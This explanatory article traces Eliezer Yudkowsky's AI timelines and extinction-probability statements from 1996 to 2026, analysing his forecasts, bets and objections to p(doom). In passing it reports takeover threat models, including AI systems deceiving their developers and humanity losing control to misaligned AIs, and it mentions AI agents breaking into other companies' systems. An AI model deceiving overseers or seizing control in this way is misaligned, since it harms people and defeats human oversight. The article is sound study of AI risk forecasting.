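# Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI timelines and probability of doom, 1996 to 2026

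## What the two numbers mean, and the dates he gave from 1996 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to spread the idea that an AI much smarter than people might kill them all. As a teenager and in his early twenties, though, he hoped for such a machine, wanted to build it himself, and readily gave specific years for its arrival.

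People now ask Yudkowsky for two numbers. One is his AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, given as a year, a range or a probability distribution. The level matters because artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human mental work, might arrive well before superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, which could take days or decades whenever it starts. The other number is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People attach different events, deadlines and conditions to it, so two people who both answer 20% may mean quite different things.

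Someone's timeline does not determine their p(doom). A person could expect AGI in 2150 and think it will almost certainly kill everyone. At seventeen, Yudkowsky had a short timeline and a low p(doom). In November 1996 he expected machines to overtake people within thirty years. A few days later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he assured the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, that the resulting "Powers" "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He argued that a mind able to question all its goals would look for one that needed no further justification, and that if human lives have objective meaning, such a mind would know it. If they have none, he added, he did not ethically care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

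### The arithmetic of "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky announced the web essay "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The Singularity, a term he took from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, was for him the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence begins to improve itself rapidly. The essay's best-known argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Researchers produce those doublings, so what counts is two years of their work. Now let AIs that run on the computers do the research. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and so their own speed, and they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. If the first doubling takes *d* years, the whole series takes

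*d* + *d*/2 + *d*/4 + *d*/8 + … = 2*d*

which is four years when *d* is two. After ten doublings the AIs think about a thousand times faster than they did at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years remains. At the end of it computing speed is infinite, on paper.

The four years measure takeoff speed, so to get a calendar date Yudkowsky also needed the year in which machines would equal people. He explained his calculation ten days after the announcement in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), a message to a man *Fortune* magazine had interviewed. He estimated that the human brain performed 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day 10^12, with computer speed doubling every eighteen months. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years, so machines would match the brain late in 2021. With eighteen-month doublings,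 the series above adds three years. He predicted a Singularity in approximately 2025 and told his correspondent that "human history ends in less than thirty years".

The two-year wording that people usually quote appears in a later revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001. In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (October 2005), the blogger Laurel Papworth copied the opening from Yudkowsky's site, including the line that the numbers "match in: 2021". Those numbers are computing speed and the processing power of the brain, and the 1996 calculation reaches the same year for the same event. So 2021 was his date for human equivalence, with the Singularity following in about 2025. Readers can easily mistake 2021 for the date of the Singularity and count back four years, which would put human-equivalent AI in 2017. Yudkowsky probably never redid the calculation when he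 changed the wording, because with a doubling every two years, the 1996 figures don't match until about 2030.

The argument holds only if the researchers' thinking speed is the sole limit on research. A chip designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chip. If every doubling includes a three-month wait for the factory, no doubling can take less than three months, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth, though very fast. The argument also requires every doubling to take the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the one before, the AIs' extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and doublings keep arriving every two years. Physical limits also rule out infinite speed, but a ceiling at a million times human speed would still leave room for twenty doublings, all within the four years.

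Yudkowsky knew that the sum was oversimplified. In the same message to the *Fortune* interviewee, he called his arguments "actually totally implausible". He compared the doublings to those of bacteria in a dish. The sum was too optimistic because real bacteria never multiply until they outweigh the planet, but too pessimistic in that bacteria cannot think. Later, in the abstract of a technical paper he posted as *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

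The weakest step is probably the assumption, which is not part of the series, that a computer with the brain's raw power can do a researcher's job. Supercomputers passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, a little ahead of his schedule, but in 2021 nobody had a program that could replace a human researcher.

### Why he wanted it sooner

Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in 2025, and his announcement of the essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get there as fast as possible. He wanted this partly because he thought smarter minds would solve in seconds the problems people were arguing about. In an earlier message in the *Singularity-worship* thread, he wrote that he wanted transhumans made "ASAP". He also feared in that message that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves out of everything they touch.

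By 1999 he had put a date on the fear. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reproduces the passage at length. Yudkowsky pointed out that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into protein, and that atomic force probes could place single atoms. He recalled a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms around 2035, and he thought recent work was ahead of it. Yudkowsky said that Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, was now saying 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010".

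He expected war to follow. He wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, and he thought that civilization had only two stable outcomes, superintelligence or extinction. He therefore already expected ruin by default a quarter of a century ago, but from weapons in human hands, and he saw superintelligence as the way to prevent it. The forecast was wrong, since the technology had not arrived by 2010. Garfinkel uses it as evidence that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident views, while granting that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made it.

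### Target dates and forecasts

The race explains some of the earliest dates he gave. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a long proposal for building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He set the target at 2010 and said that 2005 would be better. He also wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future" and that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for reaching the goal before more destructive technologies arrived. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both take longer to develop, but said nobody could count on having until 2020.

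A blunter version of this still circulates, without a source or a date, in which he says that he does not "project" when the Singularity will occur but has a "target date". He would like it to happen in 2005, and thinks he would have a reasonable chance of managing it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He describes the Singularity Institute as already operating and wanting to finish in about 2008, so he most likely wrote this after the institute was founded in July 2000. He had already expressed the idea in June 1999, in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, where he said that a "Singularitarian" like himself differs from a futurist only in seeing goals where the futurist sees possibilities. That October he posted a "hoped-for timeline", *The next 100 months*, in which the institute asks in July 2007 to use one day of the world's spare computing power, and announces the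 next day that it is testing an AI.

The clearest example is his September 1999 reply, *Re: Singularity?*, where he gives a forecast and a wish side by side. He thought AI researchers would need until 2020 if he was not running things, but he would "like" to have it done by 2005. Some lists of his failed predictions include a Singularity in 2005, which treats the wish as a forecast. The wish still involved some prediction, because nobody sets out to finish a project in five years without believing that it can be done in roughly that time. The hundred-million-dollar remark also contains an estimate of his chances.

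He also made plain forecasts. In October 1997, in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, he gave 2008 as the most probable year for the Singularity, using what he called "my oddest calculating method yet". He reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for each year that passed. If that continued, the expected date and the current date would meet halfway between 1995 and 2020. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that the Singularity always seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away, and doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky, working from memory, attributed that figure to the roboticist Hans Moravec. The forecast was extrapolated from two points, one of them half remembered, and he seems to have made it more for fun than out of confidence in the method.

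Yudkowsky meant his 2001 forecasts seriously. Garfinkel quotes a statement from that year in which he expected his own team's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That January a reader asked him why his date had moved from 2025 to 2008, and he gave his reasons in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. The main one was that he had stopped picturing seed AI as the work of the whole human race and had figured out "how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it would need by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain uses parallelism to do what a fast processor can do in sequence. On his 1996 assumptions, each factor of ten is worth about five years, so this change alone would move human equivalence from 2021 to between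 2002 and 2007. Nanotechnology had also advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had begun to ask when he needed to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity, a question that is useful for planning but provides no evidence about when AI will arrive.

His estimate depended mostly on his belief that he knew how to build the AI, and he had produced little to support that belief. When Samantha Atkins asked in the same thread where the design, funding and staff were, he replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down.

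In October 2001 he wrote in *Re: Posthuman Politics* that the years 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum" for the Singularity, or 2005 to 2025 if nobody organized a drive for it. He called a Singularity in 2050 "beyond the fringes of probability" unless there was a nuclear war or a violent revolt against machines. Eugene Leitl, another member of the mailing list, had remarked that forecasters who choose 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish because they may be in an old people's home, or frozen, by then. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that he could bear to be shown wrong in public. Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he gave the same range and said that 2008 to 2015 was the more likely part of it.

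Both ranges have now passed without a Singularity. A single miss would not count for much, since even sound 90% ranges miss one time in ten. But in January 2001 he had also called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", so he gave almost no chance to what happened. He later explained that he had started from his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outward until anything beyond them seemed unlikely. A range built this way still depends on the first guess, and his first guess depended on a design that did not exist.

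### What he took back

On his personal website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes every date above. He adds that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power that his 1996 calculation relied on. He does not mention there having forecast particular years for the Singularity, or discuss why he had been so sure of them.

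He was more specific about another error in December 2004, when he wrote in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that he had been mistaken earlier in life about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He had assured the Extropians of this benevolence in 1996, and his hurry had depended on it, because a superintelligence that may not be kind can't be relied on to rescue anyone from nanotechnology or anything else. Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes focuses on how long he took to see the danger in AI and doesn't address his failed forecasts. This complaint looks fair for Yudkowsky's writing on the website. In later years he mostly refused to name new dates.

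## His statements about when, from 2006 to 2026

After 2005 Yudkowsky went from naming years to arguing that nobody could know the timing. In a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that nobody can look up the annual odds of an AI catastrophe in actuarial statistics, as one can for asteroid strikes. He has still given some clues to what he expects, including a bet, a probability for a mathematics contest and several offhand remarks.

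These clues give dates for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people mean by a timeline, from the arrival of an AI with particular abilities to everyone being "actually and physically dead". For Yudkowsky the first and last of these are close together, because he expects a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone fairly soon. Extinction dates are harder to convert into AGI dates for someone who expects a slower or safer transition.

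### The bet with Bryan Caplan

The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the fear of AI ending the world is fanciful, announced a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) reproduces the full terms in Yudkowsky's words. They make this a bet on human extinction. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if machines have taken everything else. He also wins if a person with a controllable AGI destroys the world on purpose.

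Yudkowsky has $100 now and expects to pay $200 multiplied by *q*, his probability that the world survives. Without discounting he breaks even when *q* is 50%, so the bet seems to show that he gave extinction by 2030 at least an even chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reads it as 50-50 odds, "albeit not totally seriously". But he can invest the $100 for thirteen years. At a real interest rate *r*, meaning interest after inflation, he breaks even when

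200*q* = 100(1 + *r*)^13, so *q* = (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

At a real interest rate of 2% a year, taking Caplan's money is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of survival is below 65%. The threshold rises to 83% at a rate of 4%, and to 100% at about 5.5%. At that last rate, even someone with no fear of AI could invest the money and repay Caplan from the proceeds. Caplan says this himself, and regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

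Even at low interest rates, it's hard to infer a probability from the bet. A bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended either, so anyone who could borrow at a real rate below 5.5% would do better with a loan than with Caplan's terms, however likely they thought extinction was. Yudkowsky probably didn't make the bet for the money. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required him to announce that Yudkowsky "strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed" and was trying to exploit this streak. The announcement is a joke, but someone who wants to lose a bet may well accept poor odds. The bet suggests that in 2017 Yudkowsky took extinction before 2030 seriously, but it doesn't support a figure of 50%.

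### Why he expects no warning

Later that year Yudkowsky published his main argument against predicting when AGI will arrive, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributed this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He argued that there will be many signs of approaching AGI but none that works like an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the end.

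He was answering researchers who wanted to put off safety work until AGI was closer. He argued that not seeing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. To know that AGI is decades off, a researcher would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people rarely know that until they have nearly finished. The date also depends on what the leading project knows, and most forecasters know only what is average for the field.

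When a panel of well-known researchers at a conference agreed that AGI was far away, he tested their claim by asking for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. When asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A random subset was asked about every *task* instead and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The two questions are so similar that the 77-year gap is hard to explain if the researchers were using any model of progress.

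The survey result is stronger evidence than the stories about inventors, since Yudkowsky picked two inventions that came early. For decades, by contrast, physicists have expected fusion power too soon. Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and argues that such statements carry almost no information. That is a reason to spread one's probability over many years rather than to favor early dates. It counts equally against the narrow range he gave in 2001. He allows in the essay that people may sometimes be able to time a development confidently a year or two ahead.

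### Dating AGI from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential timeline forecast of the period. She estimated how much computation the brain performs, used that to estimate how much it might take to train a comparable AI, and projected when somebody could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten gives her results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky attacked the method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a long imaginary dialogue.

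The dialogue starts in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put the brain at 10^13 operations a second, extended a graph of computer speeds and expected human-level AI in about 2010. Supercomputers got there in 2008, so he had almost exactly the right date for the hardware, and no such AI followed. Yudkowsky says that the timing depends on three quantities and that Moravec could graph only one. Call the computing power available in a given year *C*(*t*), researchers' knowledge *K*(*t*), and the computing power they need at that level of knowledge *R*(*K*). AGI becomes possible in the first year when

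*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

Available computing power, *C*, rises fairly smoothly. Nobody has a good measure of knowledge, *K*, and all anyone knows about *R*, the computing power needed for AGI, is that it falls as knowledge grows. Estimating *R* from the brain assumes that the first AGI will use computation roughly as a brain does. Yudkowsky saw no more reason to expect this than to expect the two to use the same amount of electricity. His own 1996 calculation made the same assumption. He admits in the dialogue that he argued badly about this as a teenager, and thinks he still owns a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005".

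Defenders of Cotra's report replied that he had mistaken a bound for a point estimate. They read the report as estimating when brute force would be enough if nobody found a better method, so AGI would arrive sooner if somebody did. Yudkowsky, who had anticipated this reply, answered that the bound holds only if brute force works at all, and he suspected that it would not. He guessed that a scaled-up version of OpenAI's exact GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what people might expect from a GPT-4.

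His imaginary opponents also object that if the estimate gives no information about when AGI will arrive, he can't call it predictably too late. He concedes the inconsistency and makes two separate claims instead, that the method is uninformative and that its dates are too late according to his own model of AI.

He has done well on the second claim. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But it finds that the report was right about scaling, and that events mostly favoured the report where critics disputed its assumptions. Yudkowsky rejected the upper bound because he doubted scaling, and those doubts have not held up well. Nobody has tested his exact guess, because developers have since added other training methods to the 2021 recipe. But in March 2023 he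 told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected the technology to get.

The essay also contains his clearest statement about his own timeline in these twenty years. He calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", because he fears that any probabilities he puts into words will be worse than his intuitions. He says he has never tried to force a median year out of his brain, but concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". A median before 2050 means at least a 50% chance of AGI by then, though "well before" could mean 2030 or 2042. Elsewhere in the dialogue he says that if the world ends through gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks, it probably ends before 2040, and he puts three question marks after the year. This forecast applies only to an end by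 gradient descent, because he thought researchers would probably have found a more efficient method by 2040.

### One forecast with odds

Late in 2021 Yudkowsky also argued with Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps. Christiano expected it to be smoother. They looked for a near-term event on which their predictions would differ, and chose an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

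In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. If Yudkowsky's probability is taken as exactly 16% and Christiano's as exactly 8%, the result should shift an observer's odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A factor of two is modest evidence, and Yudkowsky's figure is also compatible with thinking that gold would probably not happen. Still, this is a rare case in which he named an event, a deadline and a minimum probability. The forecast was about mathematics and did not commit him to any date for AGI.

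### Remarks from 2022 onwards

In April 2022 Yudkowsky criticized Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, after its expected date for AGI had moved several years closer. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others slowly update in directions you took six years earlier. He did not offer a year of his own. His complaint relies on the rule that a forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should therefore move it now. The rule is sound, but estimates that follow it can still move in the same direction several times by chance, so a few such moves don't prove that a forecaster has broken it.

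His other statements are mostly brief answers to questions, or asides. The table sets them beside the earlier ones.

| Date | What he said or agreed to | Event | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $100 now against $200 in 2030 | Extinction through AI by 2030 | Bet, partly a joke |
| Late 2021 | Above 16% by the end of 2025 | AI at Olympiad gold standard | Forecast with odds |
| December 2021 | Median "well before 2050" | AGI | Reluctant forecast |
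| December 2022 | A tweet about children living "to see kindergarten" | Extinction | Hint |
| March 2023 | Young people should not expect a long life | Extinction | Hint |
| April 2023 | After "zero to two more breakthroughs" | AI smarter than humanity | Guess with no year |
| February 2024 | Nearer five years than 50; perhaps two, perhaps ten | The end of humanity | Loose forecast |
| February 2025 | Possible in a year or two; "moderately surprised" if two decades away | AI more capable than any human | Loose forecast, written jointly |

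American children start kindergarten at about five, so in the 2022 tweet Yudkowsky treats death before roughly 2028 as a real possibility. He gives no odds, and a parent could be alarmed by a 5% chance as well as by a 60% one. His advice to young people in the Fridman interview is even vaguer.

In his 2023 TED talk he said that nobody knows how to calculate when AI will become smarter than humanity, but offered a "wild guess" that it would take "zero to two" more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the 2017 design on which modern language models run. Converting this to years requires assuming a rate of breakthroughs. The transformer came five years after the 2012 image-recognition result that set off the deep learning boom, and at that pace his guess would mean anything up to about ten years. A single interval is weak evidence for the rate, though the result happens to match what he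 told the *Guardian* ten months later.

The *Guardian* remark is the nearest he has come to a date since 2002. He prefaced it by saying that he would give probabilities only if put against a wall. Counted from February 2024, five years ends in 2029, and the range of two to ten years runs from 2026 to 2034. He attached no percentage to the range, so it isn't clear how likely he thought it was that people would still be alive in 2035.

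The 2025 statement comes from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky wrote with others at MIRI. It appeared on MIRI's website in February and on the forum LessWrong in August. They wrote that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. One reader might take "moderately surprised" to mean a 5% chance of it being that far off, and another 25%. The wording had to satisfy six authors, so it may be less precise than Yudkowsky's own view. It is consistent with what he told the *Guardian*, and puts most of the probability before 2045.

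That September he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It repeats the 2017 argument that the timing of superintelligence is hard to predict but the result of building it is easy to predict. Yudkowsky, who has compared timelines to astrological signs, did not start naming years when he publicized the book. On its first anniversary Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, celebrated "still being alive and fighting" (So8res is Soares's username). They wrote that over the past year AI agents had learned to automate hours of programming work and had broken into other companies' systems.

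### The explicit odds of November 2026

By then, other people were attaching probabilities to dates. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the work. On 16 November, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

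Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, was more confident. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He also put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert at more than 50%. When Patel introduced him as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, he corrected this, saying that without a substantial slowdown people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs, which is different from everyone dying.

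Christiano's forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a condition and a probability, so people can start to score it in a year. If developers don't slow down and no superintelligence appears, the result will favour somebody who said 1% over Christiano by about 1.5 to 1. If one does appear, it will favour Christiano by 33 to 1. Yudkowsky's remark to the *Guardian* is compatible with either result, and nobody could clearly call it wrong before 2034. His vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether he has changed his mind. By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and that after METR's estimate he and his co-authors all thought it likely in 2027. Readers can see how far he moved and judge whether the evidence justified it.

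A jump like that gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, since a forecast that shifts so far on one report was not very secure. The new forecasts are also consistent with the 2017 essay, which allowed that someone might predict the timing of a development a year or two ahead. These forecasters were looking about that far ahead, and they used an estimate from evaluators who had worked inside a leading company.

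They still disagreed widely. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel he gave the explosion Kokotajlo expected a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median for full automation was 2040. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured only how fast AI was automating AI research. An AI that excels at research may still need data from other fields before it can beat the experts in them, and collecting that data could take years. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and advised people to plan both for that and for a longer wait.

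## His stated chance of extinction, and why he objects to giving one

Yudkowsky has been much clearer about the outcome than about the date. Since the early 2000s he has gone from warning that a superintelligence might kill everyone to being almost certain that it would. But he has given a percentage only a few times, and he wants people to stop asking for one.

### From even odds to near certainty

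Around 2011, in an online argument with the science fiction writer Greg Egan, he said that the odds of badly made AI wiping people out were "easily larger than 10%". He said he would switch from AI to other dangers, such as nanotechnology, if somebody could show that the odds were below 1%.

Yudkowsky later recalled a higher figure. In April 2022, he wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be "around the 50% range". Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports this as his credence in doom in the early 2010s. Yudkowsky did not say which years he meant, so the date is probably Garfinkel's inference. A figure recalled years later is weaker evidence than one written down at the time, though "easily larger than 10%" is compatible with 50%.

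The recollection comes from "Death with Dignity", a post he published on 1 April 2022. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls it "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky and Soares approved a colleague's comment saying that the only jokes were the title, which announces dying with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and the last answer, which pretends the rest is a joke. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to get a powerful AI to want what its makers intend), "or even try very hard".

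He gave several reasons. MIRI had worked on alignment for years without solving it, and he thought nobody else's approach would work before someone built a dangerous AI. He expected managers to carry on even if researchers saw signs that a system was planning to deceive them, because the signs would be uncertain and competitors were close behind. If the more careful companies stopped, he thought another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He and Soares had gradually grown gloomier, according to the comment they approved.

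In 2023 he took this view to a wider public. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, he hoped for a ten-year lull in AI progress but said this was "not what I actually predict". In March he wrote in *TIME* magazine that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everybody on Earth dies. In his April talk, published as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called for an international ban on large training runs but said he did not expect one, and expected instead "that we all just die".

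In the *TIME* article, he described what would happen if people built such an AI, and in the TED talk he also predicted that they would build it.

### The 99.5% figure

The most exact number anyone attributes to Yudkowsky comes from a journalist's memory. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a *New York Times* profile published on 12 September 2025, Kevin Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Roose does not say when they met, by what date AI was supposed to kill him, or whether the figure assumed that somebody would build superintelligence.

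Yudkowsky probably meant only that he was nearly certain AI would cause human extinction. Taken literally, the claim would mean he expected AI to kill Roose almost at once. A forty-year-old American man has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying in any given year, so ordinary illnesses and accidents would account for the remaining 0.5% in about two years.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out that same month, makes a conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues, Yudkowsky among them, call extinction the "expected outcome" under a similar condition, and they argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. To get from a conditional probability to an overall one, a reader also needs the chance that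 somebody builds the thing. Leaving other causes of extinction aside,

*P*(extinction) = *P*(someone builds it) × *P*(extinction, if someone builds it)

Suppose a reader of the book thinks superintelligence is 99% likely to kill everyone if it is built, and that a worldwide ban has a 60% chance of holding. Their p(doom) is 0.4 × 0.99, or about 40%. If they gave the ban a 10% chance of holding, it would be 89%, and if they gave it a 90% chance, about 10%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is only 50% likely to kill everyone, but is sure that companies will build it, has a p(doom) of 50%. That is higher than the first reader's 40%, although this person thinks the technology is much less dangerous.

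*In partial defence of p(doom)*, for example, gives about 80%, and says the other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If that ban accounts for 18 of the 20 points, the probability of doom without a ban is about 98%.

The figure Roose remembers could be either overall or conditional. If it was overall, Yudkowsky must have thought that all possible bans and delays combined had at most a 1 in 200 chance of saving everyone. That would fit his gloomy TED talk, though he ended it by saying that maybe humanity would wake up one morning and decide to live. If the figure was conditional, it doesn't indicate how likely he thought bans were to work.

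Conditional figures have problems too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objected that developers will be using new techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so a figure for present techniques could greatly overstate the risk. The commenter also expected people to repeat the conditional figure as if it were a forecast. Yudkowsky's phrase "anything remotely like" allows for some change in techniques, but he and a critic could easily disagree about how much.

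### Log-odds and "Death with Dignity"

A 99.5% probability of doom leaves a tenth of the chance of avoiding it that a 95% probability does, though the two percentages sound similar. The difference is clearer in odds, where 95% is 19 to 1 and 99.5% is 199 to 1. In base-2 log-odds, which count the doublings needed to reach those ratios from even odds, the two probabilities are 4.2 bits and 7.6 bits.

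Suppose humanity's odds of survival are 1 to 199, and somebody's work doubles them to 2 to 199. The chance of survival rises from 0.5% to about 1%. The same doubling at even odds would raise it from 50% to 67%. Both doublings add one bit, but the second looks far more worthwhile. On a graph of probability against log-odds, the curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was so far into the flat part at the low end that people would find it hard to keep trying.

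He therefore suggested that they count bits, which he called dignity. A project that doubles the odds of survival earns one bit, however poor the odds remain. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* describes this as changing one's goal from humanity surviving the century to raising the log-odds that it does.

The two goals can favor different projects. If the chance of survival is 0.5%, a project that is sure to add one bit raises it to 1%. A long shot that has a 10% chance of producing even odds, and otherwise does nothing, raises it to about 5.5%. But the long shot adds only 0.76 bits on average, so someone maximizing dignity would choose the sure project. Yudkowsky would probably deny that anybody has such a long shot. He warns in the post that a scheme that seems 40% likely to work in a complicated, untested field has a 0% chance of working in real life.

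When a user called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable result of this talk of remote log-odds, Yudkowsky replied that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number". The method works without one, because an optimist who gives humanity an 80% chance of survival and a pessimist who gives it 1% can agree that a project is worth one bit, meaning that it doubles the odds of survival. That would raise the optimist's estimate to 89% and the pessimist's to 2%.

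But he also wrote in the post that doubling humanity's chances would take them "from 0% to 0%". If he was rounding to whole percentages, the doubled chance is below 0.5% and the original below 0.25%. The chance of doom would then be above 99.75%, even higher than the figure Roose remembers. According to the comment he approved, the 0% wasn't strictly literal. Readers still argued about what he meant, with guesses from 0.1% down to one in a billion.

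### Five objections to p(doom)

Some time after "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky set out his objections in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they started trading p(doom) instead.

Yudkowsky first objects that a useful probability of doom depends on what people do. The ban example above supports this, and most of the commenters who discussed it agreed. One said that the valuable numbers are the chances of a bad outcome given particular facts about the AI and a particular plan for controlling it. But this is a reason to give several probabilities instead of one, which Yudkowsky doesn't do.

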